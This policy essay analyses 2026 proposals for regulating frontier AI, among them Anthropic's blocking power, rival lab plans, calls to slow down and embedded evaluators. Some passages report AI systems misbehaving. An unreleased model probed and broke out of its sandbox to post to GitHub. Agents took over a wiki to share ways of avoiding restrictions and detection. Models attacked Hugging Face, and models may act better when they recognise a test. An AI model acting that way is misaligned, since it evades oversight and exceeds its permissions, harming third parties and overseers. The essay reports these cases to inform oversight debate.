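The D.C. Circuit's ruling is more troubling for supporters of a blocking power. Hegseth had acted immediately, citing urgency, and two of the three judges accepted that justification. Officials could describe almost any dangerous AI model as an urgent threat to national security. Court review would then offer little protection if the law had a broad emergency exception or if judges largely deferred to the government's view of the risk.

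Anthropic's October draft bill went to the opposite extreme by denying the government any deference. A better compromise might let the government stop a model immediately for a short, fixed period, but require officials to show a court their evidence to extend the order. That would limit the damage from a bad order without requiring officials to win a lawsuit before they could act.

Congress should also separate the regulator from the customer. Michael was trying to get better terms from Anthropic while assessing whether the company was a threat. An agency that buys models, or wants to use them in ways a lab has refused, should not decide whether those models are too dangerous to release.

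Hegseth wanted Anthropic to permit more uses of Claude, while a safety regulator would mostly need to prevent uses or releases. Congress could give a regulator the power to block a model without the power to make a lab provide one, and could forbid it to make approval depend on a lab's other contracts or political speech.

The case shows that written safeguards are not enough if courts will not enforce them, but it doesn't defeat the argument for letting the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had more reason than any other lab to distrust the administration, yet in June, with both lawsuits undecided, it asked Congress to give the government that power. Its November outline included procedural safeguards for using it.

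## Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for mandatory testing and a power to block models

Anthropic made this proposal on 10 June 2026, the day after it released Claude Fable 5 and two days before the government forced the model offline. It published an essay by Amodei together with its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations that legislators could turn into law. In the essay, Amodei writes that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards. The framework is less strict, giving legislators several ways to "block or deter" dangerous models, some of them fairly weak.

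### Why transparency was no longer enough

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei first defends Anthropic's earlier support for lighter laws. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. He says Anthropic had repeatedly run into this problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a company fixes a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, he writes, the ones that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the work. Laws are also harder to revise than company policies. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws, hoping they would produce the evidence for better-targeted rules later.

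By June 2026 Amodei thought Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from AI acting on its own soon after that. He also worried that the steps governments were starting to take were at least a year behind the technology.

This is a strong case for rules on hacking, but the biological danger was still a prediction. The transparency laws also contributed little to the evidence, since Anthropic had been testing its models for dangerous abilities since 2023.

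Amodei's second explanation for the earlier restraint is that weaker measures "felt like all that was possible". That may be true of 2025, but it doesn't fit 2024, when California's legislature was considering a much stricter bill and Anthropic asked for a weaker one. His first explanation, that nobody yet knew what to require, fits 2024 better.

By June, a 269-page congressional draft called the Great American AI Act already included independent audits, reporting duties and whistleblower protection, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Anthropic's main addition was the power to block models, which the company describes in its summary of the proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as going beyond both current law and the bills then before Congress.

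### How the scheme would work

The rules would cover only companies that exceed both 10^25 computing operations and a financial threshold for either AI revenue or research spending. A government agency, which Anthropic does not name, would review these criteria at least once a year.

Each covered lab would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research and development. The fourth counts only if it could speed up or worsen one of the other three, so in June Anthropic was not yet proposing to regulate self-improving AI as a separate danger.

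The lab would publish a safety framework, name the executive responsible for it, and certify every year that it had followed the framework. When it released a significantly more dangerous model, it would publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities and test results. Its risk reports, due every six months, would have to cover any internal model substantially riskier than the ones it sold. Anthropic already publishes such reports, so this part would require little extra work from it.

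Anthropic says an outsider who reads the public version of a risk report should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who has seen all the company's information. Anthropic itself may find this standard difficult to meet, as METR's October review suggested.

Labs would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Anthropic took most of the definition from California's SB 53, but theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt. The definition would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face a month later, which also fell below California's threshold. OpenAI's plan of the same month had a similar gap because it required reports only on incidents involving deployed models.

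Within six months of the law's enactment, each lab would also have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the lab's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review in which it agreed or disagreed with the lab's assessment of each risk. It would have to protect trade secrets and security information but could otherwise criticise the lab freely.

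Amodei suggests the evaluator could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The June framework recommends that governments set standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. Public money or a common industry fund could pay for evaluations, so that evaluators would not depend on the labs they judge. Anthropic presents the licensing and the funding as options, but the scheme would be much weaker without them.

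The agency could act in four situations:

1. The lab has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
4. The lab or the evaluator found that the lab's models, as deployed and with their safeguards working, pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

It could then fine the lab, bar it from releasing more models until the lab fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

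Fines for skipping an evaluation or failing to report an incident would grow with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic doesn't propose rates, but if a legislature chose 1% of revenue for a first violation and 2% for a second, a lab with $10 billion in revenue would owe $100 million and then $200 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

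Anthropic also lists ways to keep officials from abusing these powers. The law could make the agency go to court for every remedy, perhaps allowing temporary orders for imminent dangers that would lapse unless a judge upheld them. It could also bar the agency from acting on its own view of a model's risk, and require equal treatment of all labs and quick court review. Legislators could combine these options, or start with a light version and strengthen it later.

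### One model's path through the scheme

Suppose a lab with $10 billion in AI revenue trains a model called Heron using 5 × 10^25 operations. That is five times Anthropic's threshold and half of California's.

In January the lab's staff test Heron for the four risks. They find that it can help a trained biologist with several difficult steps towards making a weapon, so they add filters that block such requests. The lab's engineers are already using Heron to write code. If Heron is substantially riskier than the lab's other models, the lab must include it in the next risk report, which may be months away.

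The lab releases Heron in March and publishes its system card. It does not need anyone's approval, and the June framework does not require the outside evaluator to finish before the release.

In June the lab publishes a risk report in which it rates the biological danger as low. The evaluator examines Heron, finds an easy way past the filters, and concludes in a review published in July that the danger is significant. The agency can now seek a fine, delay the lab's next model or, in an extreme enough case, restrict access to Heron. By July the public has been using Heron for four months. If the lab had published the weights in March, restricting access in July would achieve very little.

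Suppose the evaluator finds nothing serious, but government biologists with access to classified information do. If Congress had chosen the option that stops the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, the agency would have to leave Heron on the market. After the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic would understandably want to guard against officials who invent a danger. But this option would also keep the agency from using classified knowledge of weapons, one of the few things the government has and a private evaluator usually lacks.

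### The comparison with aircraft, cars and medicines

Amodei calls cars, aeroplanes and drugs the best analogy for AI at its current stage, because they are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He singles out the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model for the regulator.

The analogy works well as a reason to regulate. Passengers can't inspect an aircraft's design, and a crash can kill people who weren't on board. The same is true of a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers. David Sacks mocked the idea as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That answers the claim that regulation would ruin the AI industry,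 but a rule's burdens can outweigh its benefits even if the industry survives.

However, American law treats the three products differently. A company needs government approval before it can sell a new airliner or drug. A carmaker certifies its own new cars as meeting federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if they prove unsafe. Anthropic's June framework is closest to the system for cars, with an independent reviewer added, even though Amodei chose the FAA as his model.

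Medicines are an awkward example for Amodei because he complains in the same essay that regulators approve them too slowly. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail or cause harm. Amodei wants them to move faster as AI improves drug development. He can hold both positions consistently by arguing that a frontier model endangers far more people than a new drug does, but opponents of his plan make the same complaint about AI, that a cautious agency would delay products that could save lives.

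The comparison with aircraft also fails because there is no agreed definition of a safe model. The FAA can require a wing to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and engineers can check whether it does. Anthropic would let an agency act on a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" but does not define "significant". Aviation regulators have also learned from decades of accident investigations, whereas an AI regulator would be trying to prevent the first catastrophe.

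During the dispute over Fable in June, government and industry had not agreed how severe a jailbreak must be to cause alarm, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Without an agreed threshold, two competent evaluators could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. A regulator might do better to start with hacking than with loss of control, because testers can at least see whether a model broke into a system.

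Models also change after release. An aircraft manufacturer needs approval for a major design change, but a lab may update a model frequently. The risk can also rise without an update, when users connect the model to new tools or discover a jailbreak. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports would be slow to reflect this. Aviation regulation partly addresses the problem, since the FAA can ground aircraft already in service. The analogy therefore supports a power to withdraw models better than it supports a single test before release.

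Finally, a model can do harm before its release. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) recounts an incident OpenAI disclosed in July. One of its unreleased models had received conflicting instructions about where to post a result, including an instruction to post it on the public website GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut it off from the internet. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, broke out and posted the result. OpenAI paused deployment of the model and built new safeguards. A test before public release would have come too late to prevent the escape.

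The June framework addresses this danger mainly through risk reports and security rules. Its remedies apply to deployment, and Anthropic does not make clear whether deployment includes a lab's own use of a model. None would let the agency stop a training run, a power Amodei added to his requests in November.

Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes, perhaps relatively soon, and that governments may then need harsher measures.

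### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed

OpenAI had published a plan for federal law on 2 June, eight days before Anthropic. In a *Financial Times* article at the start of July, Altman also proposed an international forum. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokerages fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it.

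OpenAI would give most of the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre.

| | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, June | Altman's forum, July | Hassabis, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | The lab and an independent evaluator | CAISI, plus private assessors it certifies | Not specified; companies undergo regular audits | Standards body, mostly funded by industry |
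| Government's role | Sets standards for evaluators, reviews findings, seeks penalties | Tests models and recommends changes | Governments join and follow common rules, with the US leading | Oversees the body and helps with national security tests |
| Blocking power | Yes, after one of four listed violations | None | None stated; members get access to advanced AI | None at first; later, models must pass to enter the US market |
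| Scope | Models above 10^25 operations from very large developers | The most capable models | Advanced models, undefined | Models above set benchmark scores, open or closed, from any country |
| Preemption | Only if federal law is at least as strong, and then narrowly | Yes, for state laws on the same risks | Not addressed | Not addressed |

In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the three men agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about how much power Washington should hold. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also saw agreement on third-party testing and called Hassabis's plan "excellent".

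The original documents support the point about testing but show less agreement on the rest. Constantin writes that all three want a single body that could restrict access to dangerous models, but OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explicitly denies CAISI any power to approve or block a release, and Anthropic would allow many competing evaluators. It is also unclear whether all three want national rules to replace state ones. Anthropic would keep the state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong, and Hassabis does not mention them in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

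The documents also differ on when testing should happen, and Anthropic's is the weakest on this point. OpenAI would require a government evaluation before a model's public release, once CAISI has the capacity. Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews up to 30 days before release and later make passing them a condition of entering the American market, which would be closer to how the FAA approves aircraft. Amodei mentions testing before release in his essay, but Anthropic's June framework does not require outside evaluators to do it. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block releases "from Day 1", whereas the framework would let legislators begin with something milder.

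Hassabis's plan was the most politically successful of the three. Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, with the SEC as overseer.

FINRA's record is discouraging, though. Kahn cites a former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages as restricted, it labelled none, but SLCG, a consultancy, thought at least 13 deserved it. An AI body that depended on a few labs for its budget could be just as reluctant to offend them.

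Hassabis's partial answer is to put independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, and eventually to have the body write tests that the labs could not see in advance. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary reviews but insisted on a precise plan for making them mandatory. Hassabis says only that this could follow quickly once the tests had proved effective, without specifying who would decide whether they had.

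In *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, the Arabic translation of his article, Altman (2026) suggests that countries would join his forum by following its rules, and that companies in those countries would undergo regular audits to keep reliable access to advanced systems. That access gives countries that need American models a good reason to cooperate, but China has much less reason, since the Chinese lab Moonshot released a model in July that nearly matched the best American ones.

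SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) raises a further difficulty. Altman cited aviation rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedents. Inspectors can physically examine aircraft and nuclear plants, but outsiders see very little inside the data centres where labs train frontier models.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) responded to the companies' proposals at a summit in June. It argued that governments should accept the offer only with enforceable rules and a role for civil society. The computer scientist Wendy Hall and her co-authors thought Altman's forum was better than leaving every country to improvise, but in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* they called for an international agency, so that a handful of companies or powerful states would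 not decide the technology's future.

### Whether the government can judge a model

Anyone who wants the government to test or block models has to explain who would do the work, and CAISI was in poor shape to do it in mid-2026. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the centre had reportedly lost influence in a struggle over which agencies should lead on AI. Because so many experts have worked at a frontier lab, a rule against hiring them would protect the agency's independence but reduce its competence.

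OpenAI acknowledges the weakness. Its plan would make CAISI's tests mandatory only after CAISI has a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI presents its plan as a list of duties, although many of them can't begin until other things are in place.

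Under OpenAI's proposal for handling delays, a lab could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its legal deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware. This would protect companies from an endless queue, the "DMV" that Sacks fears, but it would also let Congress make the testing requirement meaningless by underfunding CAISI. A lab that expected a bad result would also benefit if the agency were overloaded. A short extension for models with worrying early results would reduce this risk with little effect on other models.

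Anthropic relies on private evaluators but concedes that a mature evaluation industry "does not yet exist". Its six-month deadline would therefore create sudden demand for a few qualified organisations. Hassabis would have the industry pay for skilled staff and the computing they need. This is probably the fastest way to get both, but it would leave the regulator dependent on the companies it tests.

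A power to block is of limited use if the regulator has to rely on the manufacturer's word to decide when to use it. The FAA, for example, had decades of experience and still let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

There are good arguments that government can do this. An agency can test a frontier model without being able to build one, as Britain's AI Security Institute has shown with Mythos Preview. Governments also know things about weapons and foreign hackers that the labs do not.

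American officials were already making such judgements. By mid-July they had intervened twice to restrict or delay frontier models, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to partners the government had approved. If officials lack the expertise to judge models, these improvised decisions are at least as worrying as a permanent agency with published rules would be.

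Secrecy makes the government's judgement harder to assess. In August the White House discussed its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but refused to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller labs were unhappy and that critics feared the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Anthropic's proposed requirement that evaluators publish their reviews would reduce this secrecy, whichever agency was in charge.

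### Too strict or too weak

People who favour lighter rules worry most about how a licensing system would affect small companies and open models. Anthropic's financial thresholds address much of this objection and of the related charge of regulatory capture, but the objection still applies to large companies that publish their weights.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in July that open models give American developers and security teams more tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). He gathered support from other companies for a letter defending open models, which OpenAI signed. Some of the benefits he describes are real, and most open models are less capable than the best closed ones. But if an open model reached the frontier, an agency that acted only after release would be too late. A mandatory test before release would be much more useful, though it is also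 the measure that supporters of open models have most reason to resist.

Critics who want stricter rules can object that Anthropic left the hardest decision to Congress. It argued that some power to block or deter dangerous models was necessary, but its list of options would let Congress choose fines and lawsuits and leave out the rest. But a flexible proposal may have a better chance of passing. CSIS found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law.

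But the same finding suggests which of the proposed options would survive. Labs already write risk reports and commission some outside reviews, so a legislature could easily require those and drop the blocking power. In the draft bill it circulated in October, Anthropic kept the blocking power but chose the cautious option of making the government go to court.

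## The September 2026 call to slow down and to place outside evaluators inside labs

In an essay on 12 September 2026, between Anthropic's June proposal and its October draft bill, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He also promised that outside evaluators could work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees. The leaders of three rival labs endorsed the essay within nine hours. Anthropic and OpenAI have since signed up some evaluators, but no law requires them to. American antitrust law may also forbid the labs from agreeing on a slower pace.

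### Anthropic's report on AI that builds AI

In June the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, published *When AI builds itself*, which gave evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain, because it counts lines of code, not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

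Claude was also doing well at research tasks that people had defined. In one standard test, a model must speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week, and the agents closed 97% using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

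The evidence that Claude can choose what to work on is much weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had pursued the wrong approach and asked its models what to do next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged the suggestions in both cases.

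Faster coding also speeds up a project only up to a limit, because the other work still takes as long as before. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the project still takes nine-sixteenths of its original time, so it finishes only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic had already run into this limit because its staff could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

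Anthropic concluded that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that a lab pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. It had used the same collective action argument in February to justify withdrawing its own promise to pause. In June it added that a joint pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, agree on what starts and ends the pause and who settles disputes, and be able to check on one another. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other labs near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also admitted that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

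### The employees' letter and the summer's incidents

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for such a slowdown. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. It had 1,224 signatories a day after its publication, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

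The letter, which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reproduced in full, warns that AI development may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Such a warning has some credibility when it comes from people whose shares and careers depend on progress. But signing required little of the labs, since the letter did not commit them to anything.

The same month, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that researchers later found OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier incident. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to swap advice on avoiding restrictions and detection. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Mowshowitz, adds that OpenAI had trained models for months while they shared what amounted to a message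 board, and noticed this only after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had less severe incidents of its own.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

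### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that Saturday, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was helping to build its successors and so had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He also said the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

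The Future of Life Institute had already called on labs in 2023 to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but no lab paused. Amodei dismisses that call because the models of 2023 could not significantly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

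This argument is persuasive about alignment research, but a slowdown also allows time for other work. The evaluators, laws and international checks that Amodei now wants take years to set up, and governments could have started on them in 2023 without waiting for stronger models to study.

Training would continue under Amodei's plan, but labs would take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

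1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the other labs.
2. Coordination among democracies. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
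3. Coordination with authoritarian states. Democratic governments seek agreements with countries such as China, starting with those that serve everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

The second step cannot give Amodei as much time as he wants. He accepts that if American labs slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. If the lead were six months, the labs could slow down by about six months in total, not a year or two. The lead may well be shorter, given how close the Chinese lab Moonshot came to the best American models in July. The plan therefore depends heavily on the third step, and Amodei acknowledges that it would be difficult to get China to cooperate.

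### How the other labs responded

Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that it was not yet clear whether the four men agreed on what "slow" meant, and none of their statements that day set a speed or a date.

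David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Anthropic kept releasing models until 30 November, when it paused general releases. Those earlier releases don't prove Sacks's point, because a company can sincerely call for a slowdown and still think that slowing down alone would achieve little.

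Going public is a better test, because Anthropic could have postponed it on its own. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but writes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman, whom Karpf trusts less, said in an interview released the same day as the essay that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

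### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Under Amodei's proposal, the evaluators would check that a lab follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of their training. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

The argument for placing evaluators inside labs is that most outside testing comes too late. Evaluators have often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may appear while a lab uses a model internally, and the risk depends on the lab's monitoring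 and procedures as well as on the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo has an interest here, since it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the summer's incidents support its argument.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after Amodei's essay, says the evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to staff. It also concedes that nobody has set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

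The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled industry money or government funding would be better.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had also begun to give employee-like access to a six-person team from METR, the nonprofit that reviews its risk reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company is also working with SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models for its work, and relies on donors. In August METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic's planned investment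 alongside Accenture, the evaluator that it pays, averages at least $200 million a year, so much more money is going into that partnership.

Anthropic can also end these arrangements. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that the company could revoke any authority METR has over it. Throwing METR out would embarrass Anthropic, which gives the evaluators some protection. But an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable, and a smaller or less well-known group would be easier to drop.

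Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Boero likewise reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company could not veto METR's conclusions. However, Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

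### METR's first assessment from inside

METR published its first results on 5 November. Its staff had started work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, and spent eleven weeks there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI.

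They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised if it were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. AP (2026) reported this finding alongside the company's calls for a slowdown.

Readers cannot check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. That is much better than silent editing, but the public must now trust METR where it previously had to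 trust Anthropic. Nobody outside could repeat the assessment, and Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Even so, METR found something that the public could not have. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure of this in the private version, where its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

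METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for a doubled pace of progress, though METR's review may not have prompted the announcement. On this point the August report also fell short of Anthropic's June standard that the public version should leave readers with much the same view as the full version. Outsiders know this only because METR had access to both versions.

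OpenAI has moved more slowly. Altman matched Anthropic's pledge on the day of the essay, but OpenAI did not sign agreements with its first four assessors, including METR and Apollo, until 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

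### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei defends embedded evaluators by pointing to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines.

This is right about the present arrangement. A bank supervisor's agency can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only ask for changes and then publish what it found. But Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. The essay calls on governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory at other labs, and in June Amodei had asked for a power to block models.

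Legal authority is not enough by itself, either. Federal Reserve supervisors knew about serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but did not make the bank fix them in time. METR also has one advantage over bank supervisors, because it can tell the public that a lab's account of its own risks is inadequate. The law generally keeps supervisors' findings confidential, so bank customers learn little from them.

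Karpf's objection about money is harder to answer. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the salary, will eventually apply for a job there and may not want to offend a future employer. Paying evaluators as much as the lab's staff would reduce the temptation, but he expects the money to come from people who have invested in Anthropic.

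A waiting period would help. In the United States, senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving the regulator before they can work for a bank they recently supervised. Evaluators could accept a similar rule, though it would make them harder to recruit in a field with so few experts. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard for its field. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found that the standard's check on conflicts of interest misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

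Karpf thinks embedded evaluators would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the energy company. The comparison does not fit METR well, because METR takes no fees from Anthropic. It fits Accenture better, because Anthropic pays the firm, which also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI and so has reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, but no such rule exists for AI evaluators.

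METR's weakness is its staff's closeness to people at AI companies. It has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to the companies' employees and that it works in a shared research centre alongside some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, and that METR also has too few people for the job.

The best evidence against the charge that METR is captive is that it criticised Anthropic's case on misalignment in October and disputed the company's account of automated research in November. But that independence depends on the character of the people now doing the work. Their successors, and evaluators with less to lose by being friendly, would still need rules on money, jobs and personal ties.

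Embedding evaluators inside labs also creates a security risk. METR reported in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access publicly available models and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation with employee-like access to several labs would be a much more attractive target.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a lab's decisions. Apollo wants labs to make definite claims about safety, which evaluators would then publicly confirm or refute. For example, a lab might claim that its monitoring covers every internal use of its models. An evaluator with a company laptop could check that, and if the claim turned out to be false, the lab would find it awkward to continue as before.

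### What existing agencies could do

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, has argued that the government does not need to wait for the labs' proposals. According to Karpf, she thinks the FTC could be much more aggressive in enforcing the rules and holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

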